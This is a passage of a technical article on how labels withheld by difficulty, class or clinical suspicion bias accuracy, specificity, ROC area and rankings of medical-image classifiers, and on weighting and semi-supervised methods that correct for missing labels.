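| 70% | 0.9, 0.1 | 580 | 85.0% | 93.3% | +8.3 |
| 70% | 0.9, 0.5 | 740 | 85.0% | 88.2% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0.9, 0 | 540 | 85.0% | 95.0% | +10.0 |
| 70% | 0.5, 0.5 | 500 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.09, 0.01 | 58 | 85.0% | 93.3% | +8.3 |
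| 70% | 0.1, 0.9 | 420 | 85.0% | 73.6% | −11.4 |
| 95% | 0.9, 0.1 | 580 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 |
| 85% | 0.9, 0.1 | 580 | 91.0% | 94.3% | +3.3 |
| 50% | 0.9, 0.1 | 580 | 77.0% | 91.9% | +14.9 |

The bias depends only on the ratio of the two labelling probabilities, so 58 labels give the same bias as 580 if the ratio is the same. Labelling half of each group gives an unbiased estimate from 500 labels, while 740 labels that favour obvious nodules give an estimate three points too high.

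The last two rows show a less obvious problem. On such a benchmark, the naive accuracy barely changes when a classifier gets better or worse at difficult cases. Raising accuracy on subtle nodules from 50% to 85% would increase the true accuracy by 14 points but the naive accuracy by only 2.4.

### Sensitivity and specificity with two classes

Sensitivity is the accuracy on malignant nodules, so the bias formula applies to it if f, A₁ and A₀ refer to malignant nodules. The formula applies to specificity in the same way, with values for benign nodules. Under class-dependent missingness, the gap between A₁ and A₀ is zero in both classes, so neither figure is biased. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) makes an equivalent assumption, called "label shift", that the class proportions change but the distribution of cases within each class, and therefore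 of the classifier's outputs for them, stays the same.

To compare this with selection by difficulty, suppose that a fifth of the obvious nodules and a fifth of the subtle ones are malignant. The classifier correctly classifies 110 of 120 malignant and 460 of 480 benign nodules in the obvious group, and 40 of 80 malignant and 240 of 320 benign nodules in the subtle group. The middle column below shows the results when 90% of malignant and 50% of benign nodules are labelled, regardless of subtlety. The last column shows the results when 90% of obvious and 10% of subtle nodules are labelled, regardless of class. Both leave 580 labels.

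| | All 1,000 nodules | Labelled by class | Labelled by subtlety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 83.6% | 93.3% |
| Sensitivity | 75.0% | 75.0% | 88.8% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 87.5% | 94.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.0% | 73.0% | 79.8% |
| Negative predictive value | 93.3% | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.3% | 81.3% | 91.6% |

(Negative predictive value is the share of nodules called benign that are benign. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity.)

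Labelling by class changes accuracy and both predictive values because malignant nodules now make up 31% of the labelled cases instead of 20%. Other popular scores also change with prevalence, including the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of the confusion matrix into a score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In an example from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), the coefficient falls from 0.70 to 0.56 when malignant cases become rarer, even though sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%.

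*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for choosing such scores, endorses accuracy only if the class proportions in the dataset match those in the target population, and otherwise recommends balanced accuracy. This is sound advice when labels are withheld according to class, but it does not help when they are withheld according to difficulty. In the last column, the class proportions match exactly, yet balanced accuracy is ten points too high, a larger error than that of plain accuracy.

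Beleites, Salzer and Sergo (2013), in *Validation of Soft Classification Models using Partial Class Memberships*, faced this problem with a program that grades brain tumour tissue during surgery. Pathologists had described many samples as between two grades, or as normal tissue with scattered tumour cells. Keeping only the samples with a definite grade would have excluded a third of the 80 patients and almost half of the 37,015 measurements. Beleites and colleagues write that "throwing away all difficult cases creates an easy problem." It would also have been the wrong problem, because surgeons wanted the program to find the edge of the tumour, where the borderline tissue is.

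A tuberculosis trial gives an idea of how large the gap within a class can be, though it tested blood rather than images. In *Blinded trial of multiplex serodiagnostic test in India*, an antibody test detected 90.8% of adults whose lung tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed, but only 52.2% of those whom doctors had diagnosed without laboratory confirmation. A test set restricted to confirmed cases would have excluded the second group. Some patients in that group may not have had tuberculosis, so 52.2% probably underestimates the test's sensitivity among those who did.

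### Three or more classes

With three or more classes, specificity can change even under class-dependent missingness. The specificity for melanoma is the share of all other lesions that the classifier does not call melanoma, and "all other lesions" is a mixture:

specificity for melanoma = 1 − Σ (share of class k among the non-melanomas × rate at which the classifier calls class k melanoma)

When the chance that a label is withheld depends only on the case's class, the classifier's error rate within each class does not change, but each class's share of the labelled cases can. With three or more classes, this can change the specificity for a given class, because specificity averages over the other classes in proportion to their shares. With two classes, there is only one other class, so its share in that average is always 1 and specificity stays the same.

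Suppose a test set contains 700 nevi, 100 melanomas and 200 benign keratoses (harmless rough growths that can resemble melanoma). The classifier calls 5% of the nevi and 20% of the keratoses melanoma, which makes 35 + 40 = 75 false alarms among 900 lesions and a specificity of 91.7%. If only a random tenth of the nevi have labels, because nobody biopsies ordinary moles, the labelled non-melanomas are 70 nevi with 3.5 false alarms on average and 200 keratoses with 40. Specificity falls to 1 − 43.5/270, or 83.9%, although the classifier treats every kind of lesion as before. Sensitivity does not change, because it involves only melanomas. If the classifier catches 80 of the 100 melanomas, its positive predictive value rises from 52% to 65%, so it looks better on this measure despite the lower specificity.

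Withholding the difficult nevi has the opposite effect. If 200 of the 700 nevi look atypical and cause 30 of the 35 false alarms, withholding them leaves 500 nevi with 5 false alarms and 200 keratoses with 40. The specificity is then 1 − 45/700, or 93.6%, about two points above the true value.

| Nevi with labels | False alarms / labelled non-melanomas | Specificity for melanoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
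| All 700 | 75 / 900 | 91.7% |
| Random 70 | 43.5 / 270 | 83.9% |
| Random 500 | 65 / 700 | 90.7% |
| The 500 typical ones | 45 / 700 | 93.6% |
| 70 of the typical ones | 40.7 / 270 | 84.9% |

Removing lesions raises the measured specificity if their false-alarm rate is above the 8.3% rate for all non-melanomas, and lowers it if their rate is below 8.3%. Removing atypical nevi (15%) therefore raises the specificity, while removing nevi in general (5%) lowers it. Keeping only easy cases does not always inflate the figure for every class. In the last row, all the labelled nevi are easy, but so few remain that the keratoses dominate and the specificity is still seven points too low.

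Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, construct a similar case, in which a class keeps its recall while its specificity drops from 7/8 to 13/16 because the mix of the other classes has changed. They study classifiers that run continuously while labels arrive late, and want to know whether a falling score means that the classifier is getting worse. They monitor sensitivity and specificity when there are two classes, and the rows of the confusion matrix when there are more. Each row is expressed as proportions, such as the share of all nevi called nevus and the share called melanoma. These proportions are not biased by missing labels if the chance that a label is missing depends only on the class.

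Clinical researchers know this effect from studies that use healthy volunteers. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* recommends that authors describe the alternative diagnoses among people without the disease, because including completely healthy participants often raises specificity, while including people with similar conditions can lower it. In the tuberculosis trial, specificity was 90.3% in healthy people and 78.4% in people with other diseases.

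Difficulty and class mix often change together, but *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to separate them. The researchers trained five types of neural network on a public skin lesion collection. They asked six experienced dermatologists to diagnose 80 easy images, which every network had classified correctly, and 190 difficult ones, which every network had got wrong. By majority vote, the dermatologists recognised 9 of 10 melanomas among the easy images and 31 of 58 among the difficult ones. Their specificity for melanoma was 87.5% on the easy images and 64.9% on the difficult ones.

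The difference in sensitivity can only reflect harder melanomas, but the difference in specificity also reflects a different mix of classes. Nevi and benign keratoses, which dermatologists often mistook for melanoma, made up 31% of the easy non-melanomas and 51% of the difficult ones. With the easy group's mix of classes, the difficult group's specificity would have been about 75%. Roughly ten points of the 23-point difference in specificity therefore come from the mix, and the other thirteen from harder images within each class. These estimates are imprecise because some classes had only two or three difficult images.

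### When the naive estimate is too low

The naive accuracy is too low whenever the labelled cases are harder for the classifier than the unlabelled ones. This can happen because cases are more likely to be labelled if they belong to the class on which the classifier does worse, as in the nodule example where labelling depends on class (83.6% instead of 85.0%). It can also happen when annotators find a case difficult for reasons that do not affect the classifier's performance.

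In medicine, the most important cause is probably that doctors investigate what looks suspicious. Suppose the hospital biopsies every nodule that the classifier flags as malignant and follows up a random tenth of the others. The classifier flags 250 of the 1,000 nodules, 150 of them correctly. Of the other 750, 50 are malignant and 700 are benign. The follow-up includes 5 of these malignant nodules and 70 of the benign ones.

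| | All 1,000 nodules | 325 nodules with a biopsy or follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 67.7% |
| Sensitivity | 75.0% | 96.8% |
| Specificity | 87.5% | 41.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Negative predictive value | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The labelled set leaves out most of the cancers that the classifier missed, which inflates measured sensitivity. It also leaves out most of the benign nodules that the classifier identified correctly, which lowers measured specificity and accuracy. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the same two errors as the typical result when only patients with a positive test receive the definitive test. The predictive values remain unbiased because the labelled nodules are a representative sample of those the classifier called malignant and of those it called benign.

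A real collection can be selected toward both harder and easier cases. In HAM10000, the biopsied benign lesions are probably harder to classify than benign lesions in a clinic, while those labelled by expert consensus are probably easier. The collection alone is not enough to determine which effect is larger.

### The area under the ROC curve

An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. With two classes, if the chance that a label is missing depends only on the class, the points on the curve don't move, so the area under it stays the same. This is the main reason to prefer the area to accuracy when class proportions are unreliable.

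Selection by difficulty changes the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malignant case scores above a random benign one, because it changes the mix of pairs being compared. In the nodule example, both nodules are subtle in 16% of all malignant–benign pairs. Only 7% of the labelled nodules in each class are subtle, so this share falls to 0.5% among labelled pairs. Suppose the classifier ranks 98% of obvious pairs correctly, 91% of mixed pairs and 68% of subtle pairs. The true area is then 0.90, and the naive area, calculated from the labelled nodules alone, is 0.97.

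*Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (2020) reports results for microscope images of polyps. A standard classifier reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.831 on all test images, 0.913 on those with high agreement among annotators and 0.660 on those with low agreement. A benchmark that kept only the high-agreement images would therefore have overstated the AUC by 0.082.

A similar inflation occurs when the classifier's output is missing instead of the label. Pavlou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries in which some vessel segments were unreadable. Counting every unreadable segment as an error gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, while the other ways of handling them, including leaving them out, gave between 0.96 and 0.99. The 0.93 is deliberately pessimistic, so the true inflation may be smaller than the gap between these figures.

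If labeling depends on suspicion rather than difficulty, the area under the ROC curve can rise or fall. Cook (2016), in *ROC curves and nonrandom data*, simulated a classifier with a true area of 0.830 on a population in which half the cases were positive. In each run, Cook drew 1,000 cases and kept the 500 with the highest selection scores.

| What decided which cases to keep | Area under the ROC curve |
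| --- | --- |
| Nothing (random sample) | 0.830 |
| The classifier's own score | 0.719 |
| An unrelated but equally predictive score | 0.936 |
| The sum of the two scores | 0.683 |

Selecting by the classifier's own score removes the cases it rated most likely to be negative. The remaining scores lie closer together and separate the classes less well. Selecting by an unrelated score makes the negatives in the sample unusually easy to spot, because the tested classifier had usually given very low scores to negative cases with a high unrelated score. The rise to 0.936 is extreme because the two scores together almost completely determine which cases are positive in this simulation. With a weaker classifier, whose true area was 0.730, the naive area was 0.804.

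The last row, where selection made a good classifier look mediocre, is probably closest to a biopsy decision, since a doctor sees the same image as the classifier and also knows the patient's history.

### Which of two classifiers is better

If two classifiers lose the same amount of accuracy on subtle cases, the naive estimate overstates both accuracies equally and still ranks the classifiers correctly. If the losses differ, the ranking can reverse. This can happen when the nodule classifier, A, is compared with a second classifier, B, that is slightly worse on obvious nodules and better on subtle ones.

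| | Obvious nodules | Subtle nodules | True accuracy | Naive accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | 95% | 70% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Classifier B | 92% | 78% | 86.4% | 91.0% |

B is the better classifier for this population, but A scores more than two points higher on the benchmark. B does better when subtle nodules make up more than 27% of cases, and they make up 40% of the population but 7% of the labelled set. The same test set can therefore be fair to one classifier and unfair to another. Meng makes the general point that data quality exists only relative to a particular purpose and analysis.

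Cook's simulation implies an even larger distortion. Suppose a hospital has used one program to decide whom to biopsy and now wants to compare it with an equally good new program that relies on unrelated information. Both have a true area under the ROC curve of 0.83. On the biopsied patients, the old program would score 0.72 and the new one 0.94.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, removed the borderline cases from a real test set of 856 blood samples from a survey of one German county. Their reference was how strongly each sample blocked the virus in the laboratory. They excluded the 241 samples with intermediate values, by a rule they had fixed in advance, and evaluated the antibody tests again. The Youden index below is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

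| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples | Youden index, all | Youden index, clear-cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 0.969 | 0.995 |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| In-house test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 0.881 | 0.973 |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 0.847 | 0.954 |

All four tests scored higher, but by different amounts, and the two Roche tests swapped ranks. That reversal may be chance, because their confidence intervals on the clear-cut samples overlap almost entirely. The more important change is that the gap between the best and worst tests fell from 0.12 to 0.045, so a buyer who saw only the second set of figures would have had little reason to prefer one test over another.

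Rankings in medical imaging competitions are fragile even when cases are not selected by difficulty. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018) examined contests in which programs outline organs or tumours. When the researchers repeatedly redrew the test cases at random, the original winner came first every time in only 21% of the tasks scored by overlap with the reference outline, and in 11% of those scored by the largest distance between the two outlines. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if one well-chosen case had been left out. These contests scored outlines, and one bad outline can weigh more heavily in an average than one wrong diagnosis. But the researchers removed cases at random or one at a time, whereas the usual selection from LIDC-IDRI removes hundreds of nodules because radiologists could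 not classify them.

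## Lung nodule and skin lesion simulations with withheld training labels

Withheld labels can also make the classifier itself worse, because a network trained on an unrepresentative set of labelled images may learn the wrong balance between classes. The scenario in which doctors label obvious lung nodules and skip subtle ones comes from a 2023 study by Sportisse and colleagues. They removed labels only from the training images, tried to correct the training for the missing labels, and scored every classifier on fully labelled test images. Their results therefore concern how good the classifiers are, not how accurate a benchmark score is.

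### Estimating each class's labelling probability

The correction assumes class-dependent missingness. Each class then has one labelling probability, and counting gives a formula for it:

labelling probability of a class = (labelled cases of that class / all cases) / (share of that class among all cases)

In the earlier example of 200 nodules, all 40 malignant ones and 80 of the 160 benign ones have labels. The formula gives (40/200) / 0.2 = 1 for malignant nodules and (80/200) / 0.8 = 0.5 for benign ones.

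The denominator is hard to calculate because the classes of the unlabelled images are unknown. Sometimes a developer can take the class shares from an outside source, such as the known prevalence of a disease. Otherwise, Sportisse and colleagues average the classifier's predicted probabilities over all images, labelled and unlabelled. They call the result the moment estimator.

The formula's accuracy depends on how well the images separate the classes. If the classifier could tell malignant from benign nodules perfectly, its average predicted probability of cancer over the 200 nodules would be 0.2, and the formula would give the correct labelling probability for each class. If all nodules looked alike, a classifier trained on the 120 labelled ones would give every nodule a one-in-three chance of being malignant. The formula would then return 0.6, the overall share of nodules with labels,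 for both classes, and would not reveal that they were labelled at different rates.

The predictions also change during training, so Sportisse and colleagues keep a running average of the estimated class shares and update it with every small batch of images. In a variant, they also use the labelling probabilities when calculating how to adjust the network's parameters.

Their other method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the classifier and the labelling probabilities that together make the observed data most probable. Each image contributes one factor:

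labelled image of class k: labelling probability of k × predicted probability of k

unlabelled image: sum over all classes k of (1 − labelling probability of k) × predicted probability of k

An unlabelled image that looks benign therefore counts as evidence that benign cases often go unlabelled. Sportisse and colleagues run this calculation first, then use the resulting labelling probabilities to train the final classifier. They prove that both estimators converge on the true values as the data grow, but they assume a fixed classifier, whereas in practice it is learning at the same time. They leave a more realistic proof to future work.

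### Weighting the training loss

With the labelling probabilities in hand, the correction is inverse probability weighting, applied to the training loss:

weighted loss = (1/n) × sum over labelled images of (loss on the image / labelling probability of its class)

If a third of the images in a class have labels, the weighted loss counts each labelled image three times. This loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss over all images when the labelling probabilities are correct and whether a label is missing depends only on the image's class.

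Unlike most semi-supervised methods, this formula does not directly use the unlabelled images. In pseudo-labelling, a common semi-supervised method, the network predicts a class for each unlabelled image, and predictions above a probability threshold are used as true labels in training. If the network has learned the wrong class balance, this training can reinforce the error.

Sportisse and colleagues keep the pseudo-label penalty on unlabelled images but subtract a matching penalty on labelled ones, scaled by (1 − labelling probability) / labelling probability. For a class with a labelling probability of one third, the factor is 2, because there are on average two unlabelled images for each labelled one. The added and subtracted penalties cancel on average, so the pseudo-labels can stabilise training without changing its objective.

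Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning*, had already addressed the same problem with a different method. Their method estimates how common each class is among all training images and adjusts training so that common classes do not dominate. It also lowers the pseudo-label threshold for rare classes. A fixed threshold of 0.95 had mostly admitted pseudo-labels from classes with many labels. The network's average confidence was above 0.95 in those classes and below 0.05 in classes with few labels.

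The gains were large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. Hu and colleagues gave the best-labelled class 50 labels and the worst-labelled class only one. FixMatch, a standard semi-supervised method, reached 65.61% accuracy, and adding both of their changes raised this to 93.79%. Either change alone gave 88% to 90%. Weighting each labelled image by the inverse of its class's label count, a simpler remedy, gave only 66.03%.

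None of these collections contained medical images, and whether an image had a label depended only on its class. Sportisse and colleagues also object that the method uses how common a class is rather than how often its members have labels, so it helps rare classes but cannot detect a common class with too few labels.

On handwritten digits with 9% of labels kept, the method of Sportisse and colleagues scored between 94.3% and 94.8%, ordinary pseudo-labelling scored 93.0%, and the method of Hu and colleagues scored 89.2%. In that experiment, the digits with the most labels were the rarest among the unlabelled images. When the digits were equally common overall, all the methods scored between 95.3% and 95.7%.

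### Testing whether labels are informative

Developers who suspect that the labelling probability differs between classes can test for this before choosing a method. Sportisse and colleagues, who call such labels "informative", fit the likelihood model twice, once with a separate labelling probability for each class and once with a single probability for all classes. If the labels are missing completely at random, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods should follow a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of classes.

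They tried this test on the skin images, with ten runs for each kind of missingness. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if missing labels were unrelated to class. When they removed labels completely at random, the average p-value was 0.68, so the test gave no false warning. When they removed labels by class, the p-value was below 0.0001 in all ten runs.

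That is a clear result on an extreme case, since the seven conditions had very different labelling probabilities. The chi-squared distribution is also partly a conjecture, because the proof again covers only a fixed classifier. A positive result also does not establish that class itself affects labelling. If radiologists label nodules by visibility alone, and benign nodules are fainter on average, a smaller share of benign nodules will be labelled. The test would then probably detect a difference between the classes.

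### The subtle-nodule experiment

For the lung experiment, Sportisse and colleagues used NoduleMNIST3D, which already excludes nodules of indeterminate malignancy. They set the labelling probability at 0.1 for nodules with a subtlety score of 1 to 3 and at 0.9 for those scoring 4 or 5. They chose these probabilities themselves rather than estimating them from what radiologists do.

The rule left 43% of benign and 8% of malignant training nodules without a label. Even the most obvious nodules should lose 10% of their labels, so the 8% implies that nearly all the malignant nodules scored 4 or 5. It is presumably slightly below 10% because of chance in the random draw. The same calculation implies that about 59% of the benign nodules scored 4 or 5.

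| Training method | Reported accuracy | Benign nodules recognised | Malignant nodules found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pseudo-labelling | 84.91% | 224 of 246 (91.06%) | 35 of 64 (54.69%) | 22 |
| Hu and colleagues | 80.32% | 197 of 246 (80.08%) | 52 of 64 (81.25%) | 49 |
| Weighted, maximum likelihood | 85.8% | 216 of 246 (87.80%) | 46 of 64 (71.88%) | 30 |
| Weighted, moments | 85.16% | 214 of 246 (86.99%) | 50 of 64 (78.13%) | 32 |
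| Weighted, moments (variant) | 82.26% | 206 of 246 (83.74%) | 49 of 64 (76.56%) | 40 |

The percentages are from the study, and the counts are inferred from them. Sportisse and colleagues label the two class columns "specificity", but the columns are almost certainly class recall. With two classes, the specificity for benign nodules would be the share of malignant nodules that the classifier does not call benign, so it would be a fraction of the malignant count. Instead, all five benign percentages correspond to whole numbers of nodules out of 246, and all five malignant ones to whole numbers out of 64. These two totals add up to the 310 nodules in the test set.

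For three of the five methods, the counts also reproduce the reported accuracy exactly. The moment method's accuracy, for example, is (214 + 50) / 310, or 85.16%. For the other two, the counts give 83.5% for ordinary pseudo-labelling, reported as 84.91%, and 84.5% for maximum likelihood, reported as 85.8%. These two reported accuracies may come from a different run or may be mistakes.

Either way, ordinary pseudo-labelling and the moment method have similar accuracy, and a leaderboard sorted by accuracy would show them a quarter of a point apart. But the moment method misses 14 of the 64 cancers, compared with 29 for ordinary pseudo-labelling, and raises 10 more false alarms. Its malignant calls are no less reliable, since about 61% of the nodules that each classifier calls malignant are malignant. Most clinicians would probably accept 10 more false alarms to find 15 more cancers.

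Accuracy is a poor measure here because most nodules in the test set are benign. A program that labeled every nodule benign would be 79.4% accurate and find no cancers. The method of Hu and colleagues is only a percentage point more accurate, yet it finds more cancers than any other method in the table.

These comparisons rest on 64 malignant nodules and one reported figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs. The 95% interval for sensitivity is 43% to 66% for ordinary pseudo-labelling and 67% to 86% for the moment method, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which nodules were in the test set. But the intervals do not cover the variation from retraining the same network with a different random start. In the skin experiment, where Sportisse and colleagues repeated the training, recall for nevi under ordinary pseudo-labelling had a reported spread of about 6 points. Variation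 of that size probably does not explain the 23-point gap in nodule sensitivity, but it may explain the gaps of a few points among the weighted methods.

### An improvement in an unexpected direction

The weights do not explain why the moment method finds more cancers. The labelled cases include 92% of the malignant nodules but only 57% of the benign ones, so malignant nodules are over-represented. Inverse weighting counts each labelled benign nodule 1.75 times and each labelled malignant one 1.09 times. That should make a classifier more likely to predict "benign", yet the weighted classifiers predicted "malignant" more often.

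The pseudo-labels are a more likely cause. If the training set has roughly the same class mix as the test set, about 95% of the unlabelled nodules are benign. Ordinary pseudo-labelling adds the nodules that the network classifies with high confidence to the training data, which makes the network more likely to predict "benign". The subtracted penalty in the corrected method offsets this effect.

The experiment cannot confirm the explanation, because the corrected methods change both the weights and the pseudo-label term. A version with the subtracted penalty but equal class weights would separate the two effects. Sportisse and colleagues report results for such a version only on the everyday image collections. On the digits, it barely changed the accuracy, from 92.95% to 93.18%. So it is unclear how much of the improvement on nodules comes from knowing which class lost more labels.

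Both methods estimated the labelling probabilities well. The error was 0.0001 for maximum likelihood and 0.0002 for the moment method, compared with 0.0627 for assuming the same probability for both classes.

### Selection by class, even for subtle nodules

The scenario is about subtlety, but the mathematics behind it is about class. Sportisse and colleagues write the labelling probability of a class as an average over its subtlety scores:

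labelling probability of class k = sum over scores s of (labelling probability at score s × share of class k with score s)

If labels are then removed at this rate within each class, a subtle benign nodule is as likely to keep its label as an obvious one, and subtlety affects only how many labels each class loses. The simulation therefore satisfies the assumption behind the correction, but it simulates only class-dependent missingness, with rates set by subtlety scores.

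Removing labels from individual nodules according to subtlety would be a harder problem. About 59% of benign nodules are obvious, but obvious nodules would make up about 93% of the labelled benign ones. Weighting every benign nodule by 1.75 would restore the total number of benign nodules, but subtle ones would still be underrepresented. The correct weights would be 1.1 for obvious nodules and 10 for subtle ones, regardless of class. Developers could apply these weights here because radiologists scored every nodule for subtlety, but a method that estimates one probability per class could not estimate them.

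Real radiologists would presumably select cases in this second way. The experiment therefore tests the correction under more favourable conditions than those in practice, and the moment method's good results do not show how well it works when the labelled members of a class are easier than the unlabelled ones.

### Seventy labels for each skin condition

In the skin experiment, Sportisse and colleagues imagine a doctor who wants to learn about all seven conditions equally and labels 70 training images of each, regardless of difficulty. That is 490 labels for 7,007 training images, or 7%. Nevi, by far the most common condition, have the fewest labels relative to their number. If they make up 67% of the training images, as they do in the whole HAM10000 collection, about one nevus in 67 has a label, compared with about one melanoma in 11.

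The last column of the table is an estimate calculated from the other two columns, assuming nevi also make up 67% of the test images.

| Training method | Accuracy | Recall for nevi | Implied recall for the other six conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pseudo-labelling | 57.7% | 66.1% | about 41% |
| Hu and colleagues | 49.4% | 50.4% | about 47% |
| Weighted, maximum likelihood | 66.4% | 91.2% | about 16% |
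| Weighted, moments | 65.8% | 85.9% | about 25% |
| Weighted, moments (variant) | 66.7% | 93.5% | about 12% |
| Weighted, with the true class shares supplied | 68.8% | 96.1% | about 14% |
| Always answering "nevus" | 67% | 100% | 0% |

The weighted methods are 8 or 9 points more accurate than ordinary pseudo-labelling. But they are no more accurate than a program that always answers "nevus", and only the version given the true class shares scores higher than that program. Sportisse and colleagues put the share of nevi at 71%, in which case always answering "nevus" would be more accurate than every trained classifier.

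The implied recall shows that the gain comes from predicting "nevus" in uncertain cases. Training on 70 images of each condition treats all conditions as equally common, whereas weighting adjusts the classifier for a population in which two images in three are nevi. Favouring nevi is the right strategy for maximising accuracy on this population, which is what the correction is designed to do. However, recall for the other conditions, which include melanoma, falls from about 41% to between 12% and 25%.

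By the same calculation, the method of Hu and colleagues has the lowest accuracy but the most balanced recall, near 50% for both nevi and the other classes. Its training objective treats all classes as equally common, which is true of the CIFAR-10 test set but greatly reduces accuracy on a test set made up mostly of nevi. Supplying the true class proportions hardly helped, and accuracy was again 49.4%.

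Sportisse and colleagues suggest that the weighted classifiers could separate nevi from other lesions before a doctor reviews the images. That would require both high recall for nevi and few melanomas misclassified as nevi, and the table does not show how often the second error occurs. A melanoma mistaken for a nevus might not reach the doctor, while one mistaken for another suspicious condition still would.

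With so few training labels, all of these classifiers score well below what is possible on these images. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% on the same benchmark after training on all 7,007 labels, and 78.0% for the best earlier model in its comparison. The gap of 17 points is about twice the gain from weighting, but it is not due to the labels alone, because the paper also used larger versions of the images and a different network.

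### If the test labels had gone missing too

If the test nodules had lost labels at the same rates as the training nodules, about 140 of the 246 benign and 59 of the 64 malignant test nodules would still have labels, according to a rough calculation from the nodule counts.

| | Accuracy on all 310 test nodules | Expected naive accuracy on about 199 labelled ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pseudo-labelling | 83.5% | 80.3% |
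| Weighted, moments | 85.2% | 84.4% |

Both naive estimates are too low because malignant nodules, on which both classifiers do worse, make up 30% of the labelled test set instead of 21%. The distortion is larger for ordinary pseudo-labelling, whose accuracy differs more between the two classes, so the moment method's lead grows from 1.6 points to about 4. In this scenario, withholding the labels of mostly subtle nodules would not inflate either classifier's estimated accuracy, as long as labels are missing at random within each class.

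If test labels were withheld from individual subtle nodules, the naive estimates would probably rise instead. Sportisse and colleagues do not break down their results by subtlety, so the size of the increase cannot be calculated.

### How missing labels can improve a classifier

The simulations so far treat missing labels as lost information to compensate for. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *An Apparent Paradox*, prove the result mentioned earlier, that a partly labelled training set can produce a more accurate classifier than a fully labelled one.

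When an undecided expert leaves a case unlabelled, the missing label shows that the case is near the boundary between the classes. A fully labelled dataset lacks this information, and its labels for borderline cases help little in locating the boundary, because cases of both classes occur on both sides of it.

Ahfock and McLachlan work with two bell-shaped classes of equal spread. The probability that a case lacks a label depends on d, the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, which is zero at the boundary:

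log odds of a missing label = a − b × d²

A large b means that blanks cluster tightly around the boundary. The information that the partly labelled data carry about the boundary is then a sum of three terms:

information = information with all labels − information in the missing labels + information in the pattern of blanks

The partly labelled data are more informative than the fully labelled data whenever the last term exceeds the one before it. The table shows this for classes whose centres are two standard deviations apart, with a = 3, so that a case exactly on the boundary lacks a label 95% of the time. A classifier's excess error is its error above the lowest possible rate. Relative efficiency is the excess error of the classifier trained on all labels divided by that of the classifier trained on partial labels, so values above 1 favour partial labels.

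| b | Labels missing overall | Missing for cases with 90-to-10 odds | Relative efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 87% | 93% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 64% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 39% | 14% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 18% | 0% | 14.8 |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 20.9 |

When missing labels are only weakly related to difficulty, as in the top row, losing them still makes the classifier worse. The highest value Ahfock and McLachlan report is 40.4, for heavily overlapping classes with 46% of the labels missing.

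These ratios can make small differences in error look large. For the classes in the table, the lowest possible error rate is 15.9%. With one measurement per case and 500 training cases, their formula gives the classifier trained on all labels an error rate only about 0.05 percentage points above that minimum, so even a twentyfold reduction in this excess would be too small to notice in practice. The excess grows in proportion to the number of measurements and reaches about 2.4 points with 50 of them, where the reduction would start to matter.

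Bell-shaped classes are also a convenient assumption, and later work has tested how much the result depends on it. In August 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues extended the result to lopsided distributions, like those used to describe waiting times, in *Favourable Missingness in Semi-Supervised Classification for Exponential Mixture Models*. They simulated 22,500 training samples of 500 to 1,500 cases each and compared three classifiers: one that used all the labels, one that used the partial labels but ignored which labels were missing, and one that used the partial labels and modelled which were missing.

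In their model, the odds of a missing label are proportional to the entropy of the class probabilities raised to a power. The table gives the relative efficiencies for samples of 1,000 cases with 30% of the labels missing.

| Power | Pattern ignored | Pattern modelled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (missing completely at random) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
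| 8 | 0.70 | 1.87 |

Ignoring the pattern of missing labels gave worse results than having all the labels in every setting that Zhou and colleagues report. Modelling the pattern gave better results than having all the labels only when the odds of a missing label rose with a case's entropy raised to a power above about 3.8. At that power, halving the entropy cuts the odds roughly fourteenfold. With half the labels missing, the threshold was higher. So the paradox is real, but it occurs only when the cases that annotators leave unlabelled closely track difficulty.

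Real labels also go missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a lost report. The software package *SSLfmm* (McLachlan and Wu, 2025) allows for both random and difficulty-related missing labels. McLachlan and Wu tried it on records of 748 blood donors. They removed 75 labels at random, then another 91 from donors on whom several trial classifiers disagreed. They then measured how well models fitted to the partly labelled data predicted the 166 missing labels.

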